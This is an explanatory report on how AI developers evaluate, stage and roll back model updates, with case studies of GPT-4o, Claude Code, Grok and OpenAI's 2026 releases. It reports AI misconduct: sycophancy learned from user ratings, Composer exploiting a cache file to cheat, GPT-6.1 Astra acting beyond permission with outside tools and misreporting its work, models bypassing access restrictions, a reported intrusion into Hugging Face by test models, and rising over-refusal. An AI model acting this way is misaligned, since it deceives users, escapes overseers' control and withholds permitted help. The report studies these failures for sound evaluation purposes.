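Han and colleagues also found that too much emphasis on Love reactions led the model to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so an affectionate goodbye is a good way to get one. This habit would have scored well in an A/B test on Love reactions. The researchers noticed the change in tone by reading the responses.

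They nevertheless recommend using the predicted reaction rate as one of several checks before launch. Across ten earlier versions of the model, the average predicted rate on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on Love reactions, and the forecast may be less reliable for a model trained that way.

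Live use also can't correct faults that users don't see. Code with a security hole may run well, so the edit could stay in place for years and count as a success. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes similarly hidden cheating in artificial training tasks. When told to rebuild a deleted feature, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what part of the missing code had looked like. The solution might have seemed fine to a user, and Cursor relied on automated monitoring tools to detect the cheating.

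### Code edits and companionship

Programming suits this kind of updating because programmers have a goal outside the conversation and tend to delete edits that interfere with it. Model developers can therefore measure how much generated text programmers keep. GitHub reports in *The road to better completions* that a new model for its Copilot assistant had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more accepted and retained characters. Counting only retained text excludes suggestions that look right at first but that programmers later delete.

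A companion character has no comparable test, because the conversation is the product. One signal Meta studied was whether a user sent another message within ten minutes, which it took as a sign that the reply was engaging. Cursor counts a follow-up against the model if the user is dissatisfied, so a reply of "No, that's completely wrong" would worsen Cursor's measure but improve Meta's.

Meta decided not to use predictions of such signals directly in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on the signal could learn to flatter. People also tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, which would teach the model to ask too few questions, whereas Cursor's faulty reward had taught Composer to ask too many. Meta used the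 predictions only to help choose training examples and relied mainly on its annotators' preferences.

Even in coding, a model can score well and still have faults that the scores don't reveal. Cognition, which makes another coding model, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that results kept improving with more training, but its staff found that the model overthought problems and checked its work excessively. Qualitative review still seems useful for coding models, at least for assessing manner and pace.

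Fast updating also depends on starting with a good model. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that people won't use a bad model, so they won't provide the feedback needed to improve it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's infrastructure, points out that a failed attempt in simulation only wastes computing time, whereas a failure in live training gives a real user a bad experience. Cassano also expects the cycle to lengthen as Composer takes on longer tasks. The model now usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but users would have to wait for an all-day job to finish before judging the result.

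### Grok's reported weekly updates

xAI's chatbot Grok answers factual questions, helps with work and makes conversation, so it has some of the advantages of a coding tool and some of the risks of a companion. Between 1 and 14 November 2025, xAI gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. The new model won 64.78% of them against the old one. This was a staged release that relied on a preference metric, and the margin is good evidence that people liked the new answers. It doesn't show whether the answers were more accurate or merely more agreeable.

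Grok 4.20, which entered public beta on 17 February 2026, may have changed more often. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, quotes Elon Musk as saying that major upgrades were arriving every week, and describes a system that updates the model from real use. The post dates a second beta to 3 March, two weeks after the first. The post is weak evidence of weekly upgrades, and it doesn't specify whether they changed the model's weights, its system prompt or the software around it. Without test results for the individual updates, we can't tell whether they improved the model.

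An update can also go out quickly with almost no checks. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, who blamed one change to Grok's system prompt on an employee who made it without asking anyone for confirmation. This was neither staged release nor metric-driven deployment, since the change went out without review or measurement.

Cursor's methods may now spread to Grok. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, has bought Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. The article describes the model as more of a tool for coding and other work than a consumer chatbot. If SpaceXAI applies five-hour updates to Grok, feedback from coding will be easier to trust than feedback from conversation.

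## Updates that passed their tests and failed in use

Developers rarely explain publicly why an update failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each done so after an update made their products noticeably worse, and most of those updates had passed the developer's own checks.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the update's sycophancy in combination with the others.

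One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do this together. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If a single change gives the ratings 10% of the total weight, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.92 to 0.81, so training favours it and a test of that change would find nothing wrong. If three changes each shift 10% of the weight towards pleasing the user, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.83 to 0.76.

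The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those on behaviour, generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive response than to the expert testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong call.

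The rollout began on 24 April. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. The company edited the system prompt that night and began the day-long rollback on Monday, so most users had the faulty version for about four days.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer post on 2 May, it said it would start treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

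OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. This gave testers' unease a formal role, which it didn't have in April. OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, so whoever approved a launch would still have to rely heavily on their own judgement.

### What OpenAI's testers had noticed

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of the decision, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. One version, known inside the company as HH, stood out in the A/B test. According to four employees, people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. By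 then, the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, handled the vibe check. A member of the team said HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

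In OpenAI's own account, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because a company can test for a named fault but can do little with a vague feeling. OpenAI could have asked the old and new versions about a few hundred bad business plans and counted how often each praised them. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

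The rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI returned users to GG, a version from late March. GG was among "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August the company released GPT‑5, which was less validating.

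An early warning had come in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't measure the April update's harm from these cases, because they were spread over a longer period and some of the people might have had a crisis anyway. But they show that the possible harm was much more serious than irritation.

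An A/B test can detect such problems if the developer looks for them. After GPT‑5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that rate by half, a test with about 112,000 users in each group would usually detect the rise, provided the classifier for those signs was accurate. Preference and return rates could both improve in the same test, even as more users showed those signs.

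### Three changes to Claude Code

GPT‑4o got worse for everyone at about the same time. Three separate changes made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, so its users reported different problems depending on when and how they used it.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. The company knew from internal tests that this slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

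On 26 March, Anthropic released a faulty change that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic says the change passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and use by its own staff. An internal experiment with how messages queued on the server and a change in how the program displayed reasoning, both unrelated to the fault, then made it hard to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

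Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison disagreed, at least for his own work. He had 11 open when he wrote about the bug, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. He may not be typical, but a tester who opens a fresh session for each new build would never encounter the bug.

Anthropic released the instruction to write shorter messages on 16 April, alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. It had tested the instruction internally for several weeks without finding a regression. Anthropic found the 3% drop, which affected both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, only when it ran a broader set of evaluations while investigating users' complaints. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

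A loss of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model gets about 70% of coding tasks right and a team tests the old and new versions on separate samples of 500 tasks. Chance alone would typically make the scores differ by about three percentage points. Detecting a real three-point drop 80% of the time would take about 3,800 tasks for each version. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed.

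The timing also made the causes harder to identify. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the reasoning bug were both active. Someone who had raised the effort setting by hand might experience only the bug, while someone who never left a session idle might notice only the lower effort. Restoring the default effort setting could not end the complaints, because the bug remained for another three days. Anthropic introduced the word limits six days after fixing the bug.

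To Anthropic's engineers, the problems with Claude Code looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. They began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems or distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes part of this difficulty to staff using different builds from the public. It also reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's early responses, and that the findings of an independent audit of session files broadly matched the causes Anthropic later gave.

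Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, test the effect of individual lines, and limit changes meant for one model to that model.

Together with the promised soak periods and gradual rollouts, these measures fit the failures fairly well. The broader evaluations would probably have caught the problem with the word limits, and a soak period might have exposed the reasoning bug. A gradual rollout would also have helped to separate the causes if Anthropic had assigned users to each change at random. But the tests had already measured the loss from the lower default effort, so to avoid that mistake, Anthropic needed to find out whether users would accept that loss in exchange for faster answers.

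### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar puzzle the previous summer, when three faults in its serving system affected Claude at overlapping times.

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault was active had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

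Overall quality scores are poor at detecting this kind of fault. Suppose misrouted answers fail 40% of the time and ordinary answers fail 30% of the time. If 0.8% of traffic is misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would take about five million graded answers in each group. If 16% is misrouted, about 13,000 would be enough. Comparing answers from the two kinds of server would take far fewer graded answers, but someone would have to suspect the servers first.

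The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One was the misconfiguration that produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters and obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed that change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The remaining fault involved the step that selects the next token. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The errors could depend on which operations had run just before, or on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported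 problems with Opus 3.

Anthropic says its usual evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a fault. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late that month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the routing error began.

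Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems Claude Code users were reporting. The 2026 faults were in the software around the model and did not affect the API, so they do not show that Anthropic broke its promise. But better checks on one layer of the system had not protected users from changes to another.

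### Grok's system prompt

xAI's failures were cruder, and its explanations leave more questions open. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on X, the social network that xAI owned. People asking about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service got the same topic.

xAI said that an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Whoever made the change had circumvented the company's code review, but xAI did not name the person or explain how they had done it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than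 a day to explain it.

X users had found a similar problem in February, when a prompt change briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its system prompts, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

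Grok failed again less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change elsewhere in the code reactivated old instructions, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). These instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to be engaging, and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

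xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and checking the effect, much as Anthropic later did with Claude Code. It deleted them and reorganised the surrounding system. In a letter to members of Congress obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She said the company conducted extensive evaluations before any update, and that it had added further tests before release. She also said that the fault was confined to the software connecting Grok to X and that the underlying model had not changed. If so, evaluations of the model alone could not have caught it.

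xAI's account may be incomplete. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an update on Sunday 6 July, a day before the supposed accident, told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI's experiments blamed the old instructions, but nobody outside the company has been able to repeat them, so the deliberate update might also have contributed.

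The July incident also tested two of the promises from May. xAI had promised to publish its prompts, but Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness did not appear in the published history, so public review could not have caught it. The monitoring team was supposed to work day and night, but xAI says it observed the bad responses the morning after the late-night update. In its first public response, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company credited X's millions of users with helping it identify problems quickly.

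### How long the faults lasted

The table shows the time to detection and the time to repair, both measured from the day each change took effect. Detection is when the company recognized a fault, often after users had complained. Some dates are approximate.

| Change | Checks it passed | Who noticed first | Days to detection | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o: combined training changes | Offline evaluations, A/B test | Expert testers, then users | 3 | 5 |
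| Claude Code: lower default effort | Internal evaluations | Users | No date given | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Code reviews, automated tests, staff use | Users | More than 7 | 15 |
| Claude Code: word limits | Several weeks of internal tests | Engineers investigating complaints | Up to 4 | 4 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | Usual evaluations and spot checks | Users | About 21 | 30 |
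| Claude: stray characters | Usual evaluations, spot checks and canary | Probably users | Up to 8 | 8 |
| Claude: token selection | Usual evaluations, spot checks and canary | Probably users | Up to 10 | 10, or 18 for Opus 3 |
| Grok, May 2025 | None, as someone bypassed review | Users | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Grok, July 2025 | None that xAI has named | Probably users | Under 1 | Under 1, by disabling it |

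Grok had the weakest controls but was repaired fastest, because a single reply was enough to show that something was wrong. Misrouted requests and missing reasoning took much longer to trace, because each bad answer looked like an ordinary model mistake. The word limits are a partial exception, since they lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the limits.

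The cases also give little reason to think that one more check of the same kind would have been enough. OpenAI already had plenty of evidence that users liked GPT‑4o, and more ratings would have made it more confident in the wrong conclusion. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had passed several code reviews, none of which reproduced the conditions in which it appeared. An automated reviewer running on Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, but the same tool running on Opus 4.6 did not.

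### Should the testers have had a veto?

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake with GPT‑4o was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over "vibe checks", testers' informal judgments of the model. The writer Rohit Krishnan is less concerned, and thinks a fault caught and reversed within days does not justify much more process.

Krishnan's argument is somewhat persuasive. If OpenAI had delayed each of the five major GPT‑4o updates by an extra week, users would have waited a total of 35 days for improvements to avoid about four days with a bad model. The delays would have done more harm than good unless the bad model's daily harm was nearly nine times the daily benefit of a typical update.

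A veto would cause less delay than this, because OpenAI's testers had already tried the model and only the updates they objected to would be held back. The loss to users depends on how often testers object to good updates. Suppose that one update in five is bad, that testers always object to it, and that an objection delays a good update by a week. If they also object to half the good updates, then over five updates users lose 14 days of improvements and avoid four days of harm, so the veto is worthwhile only if the daily harm is more than 3.5 times the daily benefit. If testers object to just one good update in ten, that threshold falls to 0.7 times.

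OpenAI's post-mortem gives no figure for testers' false alarms. Testers were right about GPT‑4o, but one case is weak evidence of how reliable they are in general. A company could measure their reliability by asking them to record their verdicts before they see any A/B results, then comparing those verdicts with what happens after release.

The return to GG is a more serious problem for Krishnan's view. OpenAI reversed the update within days, but GG, the version it restored, was also sycophantic, and some of the behaviour remained. Fast rollback works only when the previous version is sound, and it may not be after several small changes in the same direction. The four-day figure also leaves out any lasting harm.

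On balance, Willison's criticism seems right for this update. By the Times' account, the testers had described a specific problem that OpenAI had recently told its model to avoid, and the company had no evaluation it could use to refute them. It could have held the update for a few days while it built a simple test. That short delay would have been worthwhile for such a widely used product, and it would not have required OpenAI to stop a launch over every complaint about tone.

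GPT‑4o is the only one of these cases in which reviewers are known to have warned of a problem before release. Anthropic's code reviewers approved the faulty idle-session change, its staff used Claude Code without noticing the fault, and several weeks of internal testing did not reveal the problem with the word limits. Spot checks missed the serving faults. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer and more empathetic, so its members may have become used to gradual changes in that direction. They objected to HH, but there is no public record of them objecting to GG.

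These cases are all failures that became too visible to ignore. Companies have less reason to write about an update they blocked because of its metrics, or one that testers disliked but users loved. The published cases therefore probably make automated checks look worse and human judgement look better than they are. Faults that nobody noticed are also missing. GG's faults might have gone unnoticed if the next update had not flattered people so much that they complained.

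## Releases that were staged, held back or shipped with known losses

Companies rarely announce that they have blocked an update, but OpenAI's reasons for cancelling one became public in September 2026. That autumn, OpenAI also released several updates that had scored worse than their predecessors on some of its own tests.

### GPT‑6.1 Astra, cancelled before release

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, a newer version of its most capable model. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but it had got worse in two other ways. It carried on with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this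 might be unsafe, and it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

The improvement and the overstepping are closely related. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and getting it to persist when it meets obstacles. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 tasks. In 80, the user would want it to find a way round, and in 20 it ought to ask first. A model that always carries on oversteps 20 times, while a model that always asks interrupts the user needlessly 80 times. The cautious model is better only if an unauthorised action does more than four times as much harm as a needless interruption. A test that counted only completed tasks would always give a higher score to the model that never asks.

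Dishonesty makes overstepping more dangerous. If a model deletes a folder without permission and admits it, the user can restore the folder from a backup, but if the model hides the deletion, the user may not find out until the backup is gone.

Pearl does not name the tests or say who made the decision. OpenAI has tests for both faults. Its 7 October safety report on two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and avoiding deception of users. The cancellation may therefore have been based on test scores rather than on the qualitative grounds that OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat as sufficient. Someone still had to judge that the two losses outweighed the gain in persistence.

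OpenAI doesn't seem to require perfect obedience. In one test of whether models get round access restrictions, GPT‑6 Sol did so 28% of the time and GPT‑6 Luna 15.9%, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). OpenAI released both models in ChatGPT that October. Their rates were lower than those of the GPT‑5.6 models they replaced, whereas GPT‑6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT‑6 Astra. That predecessor had also set a fairly high standard, since OpenAI had found it less likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. If the direction of change decided these cases, OpenAI could accept a level of obedience in one model that it would reject in another.

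### GPT‑6 Astra, released by customer group

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra in stages that September. Some cybersecurity customers got it first, on the 3rd, and other paying customers were to follow, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. People on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan got no access.

OpenAI decided separately who could use Astra and what they could do with it. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing severe risks. According to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, the ordinary version therefore refuses advanced security work, such as writing a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system). OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to the advanced functions first,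 then extend access to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Vetted specialists can use the less restricted version to confirm that a vulnerability is real or to analyse malware.

This kind of staging gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. A canary has a different purpose. Its users should resemble the whole user base, so that the faults they encounter predict everyone else's. Here the developer deliberately chooses the people least likely to misuse the model. If 1,000 vetted specialists used it without any misuse, the rule of three would put the plausible rate among such specialists at no more than 0.3%. That limit would not apply to other users, including the attackers whom vetting keeps out.

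OpenAI has also staged releases for other reasons. In June 2026 it limited GPT‑5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains. In September it phased GPT‑6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT to keep the service stable, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). Phasing in a model is a sensible precaution because servers can fail under a sudden load, but it doesn't test the model's behaviour.

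Staging a release by customer does not limit the harm a model can do before it has any customers. Стандарт reported that in July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that a research model never meant for release played a main part in the attack.

### GPT‑6 Luna, released with lower scores

GPT‑6 Luna reached free users of ChatGPT on 8 October with at least one serious known loss. OpenAI tests how models treat users under 18, including whether they encourage emotional dependence. 华尔街见闻 reports that Luna scored 0.734 on that test, down from 0.927 for GPT‑5.6 Luna. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, failures rose from about 7% to 27%. That is a large decline, though the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower because OpenAI chooses difficult conversations for these tests.

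Luna's answers had also become much longer. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical questions, the average went from 2,920 characters to 5,289.

On 29 October OpenAI updated Luna to make its answers more concise and less excessively flattering. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* gives an example of what the update was meant to remove, "Excellent question!" at the start of nearly every reply. The update went to free and Go users and to people who weren't logged in. Plus and Pro subscribers would get the updated model only as a fallback after using up their allowance of the main model.

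Infobae (2026) reports the results OpenAI published that day in an addendum to Luna's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. The table also includes GPT‑5.6 Luna's August scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). All scores are out of 100 and adjusted for answer length.

| Test | GPT‑5.6 Luna, August | GPT‑6 Luna, 7 October | GPT‑6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
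| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

The October update lowered all four scores. For two of them, it was the second decline in a row. Comparisons with the August column are rougher because OpenAI sometimes changes or corrects its tests. On 22 September, for example, it revised GPT‑6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original evaluations, so a launch gate that used the original scores would have relied on the wrong numbers.

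On MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers in mental health situations, Luna's score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score had the same standard error and the errors were independent, the fall is about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

The updated model also did worse than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures of factual error, though better than GPT‑5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed these results only in a chart, without exact figures. In August it had used three sets of prompts and reported two rates for each, the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. Shorter answers can raise the first rate without any new mistakes. If an answer makes 20 claims and one is wrong, cutting four correct claims raises the rate from 5% to 6.25%. But cutting claims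 can't raise the second rate, because it can't put an error into an answer that had none. If OpenAI used the same six measures in October, both rates rose, so shorter answers can't explain the whole increase and the model probably made more mistakes.

### Why no metric could settle the choice

Judging whether Luna's health answers had improved requires deciding how to account for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's marking criteria. OpenAI therefore ran several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much length adds to the score. On the main test, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters over 2,000 and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter.

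GPT‑6 Luna's average answer shrank from 3,361 characters to 2,970 in the October update. If OpenAI kept the August length penalty, the model's score before adjustment for length was about 58.5 on 7 October and 54.0 on 29 October, compared with 50.7 for GPT‑5.6 Luna. Both versions of GPT‑6 Luna would then beat their predecessor before the adjustment, but they score below it afterwards. The adjustment is reasonable because people don't want padding, but it can't distinguish padding from useful detail, such as a warning about a drug interaction.

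According to Infobae, the AI site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's release note had no example conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much flattery the update removed, though they can see how much it reduced accuracy.

A good measure of flattery would help, but it would not settle whether to release the update. Suppose the update halved needless praise but added one factual error per hundred answers. Someone asking for a birthday message might accept that trade, but someone checking a medicine dose would not. An average over all users combines these cases, and a person has to decide how much weight each gets. User ratings can't reliably supply the weights, because people rate sycophantic answers more highly, as Cheng and colleagues found.

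Whether an update passes a fixed rule also depends on the version it is compared with. A rule that no guardrail may get worse would have blocked the October update, but the update would have passed if the developer had compared only its factual errors with those of August's model.

The case for this release looks weak on the published evidence. Free users also ask chatbots about their health, and a fall of 4.4 points on the hardest health questions is a large loss to accept for a reduction in sycophancy of unknown size. Reducing sycophancy is still a worthwhile aim, since it may do harm that HealthBench doesn't measure. OpenAI may also have had internal results that justified the exchange, but it could have published them alongside the losses.

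In August, OpenAI released the chat version of GPT‑5.6 Sol despite conflicting test results on self-harm. The model did significantly worse than the one it replaced in simulated conversations with adversarial users, but an experiment with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

Both results could be right, because adversarial simulations may provoke faults that ordinary users almost never encounter. The live experiment could also have been too small. If an update raises the rate of harmful replies from 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 conversations, a test needs about 7.8 million conversations in each group to detect the increase reliably.

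### Which changes trigger a new assessment

OpenAI reassesses severe risks even for fairly modest updates. In August it tested the updated chat versions of GPT‑5.6 Sol and Luna, although it had already assessed the July models of the same names. Its coding tool, Codex, continued to use the July models. OpenAI ran four biology tests of whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work, and both updated models exceeded its warning threshold on three of them. Neither exceeded the threshold on the two tests used for the more serious "Critical" level. OpenAI gave both the same risk ratings as the July models.

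It also rated the 29 October version of Luna, which kept the previous version's safeguards. On 26 October, OpenAI published a separate safety report, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT‑6.1 Terra, another model in the family.

Retesting matters because risk ratings can change quickly between versions. The GPT‑6 models that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in early October were below two of the company's thresholds for severe risk: "Critical" for cyber capability and "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. GPT‑6.2, which began replacing GPT‑6 for paying users less than seven weeks later, on 23 November, reached both, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

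A developer can also publish an assessment after releasing the update it describes. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. It published the safety results on 27 October, so outsiders had no figures to check for the first 24 days.

The law leaves developers considerable discretion. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to update their report on a model if they have reason to think their earlier case for accepting its risks no longer holds.

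A one-line change to a system prompt would be hard to call a substantial modification, even if it affected every answer. A weekly checkpoint that differed only slightly from the previous one probably wouldn't qualify either. Such changes could add up without ever triggering a report, unless the developer limited how far the model could drift from the last fully assessed version. Medical device makers agree on such limits with the regulator in advance, but AI developers mostly set their own.

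These assessments also focus on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. An update that made a chatbot more flattering but no more capable would probably not trigger one, so developers would have to catch the problem in their ordinary launch process.

### What caution costs

OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra was due in October. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT‑6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The cancelled model might have brought some of that gain a few weeks earlier, but the delay seems a small loss compared with releasing an agent that acted without permission and misreported what it had done.

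Delay is harder to defend when the update fixes a safety fault. GPT‑6.2 followed OpenAI's safety policy 91% to 94% of the time in difficult conversations with users under 18, up from 77% to 80% for GPT‑6, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). OpenAI released the update to paying customers first and gave no date for the free and Go plans. Teenagers are probably more likely than adults to use a free plan, and Luna, the free users' model, had shown the steep fall on emotional dependence in October.

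The delay may have little to do with caution. GPT‑6.2 is based on Sol, a more expensive model than Luna, and OpenAI may not have had the computing capacity to give it to everyone. Either way, staging by subscription protects free users from new faults but also makes them wait for safety improvements. A developer could instead release a safety fix separately, or start with the users who most need it.

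Building caution into a model can keep people from benefiting from it, as delaying an update does. Geekweek reports that GPT‑6.2 refused legitimate requests slightly more often in tests with difficult prompts.

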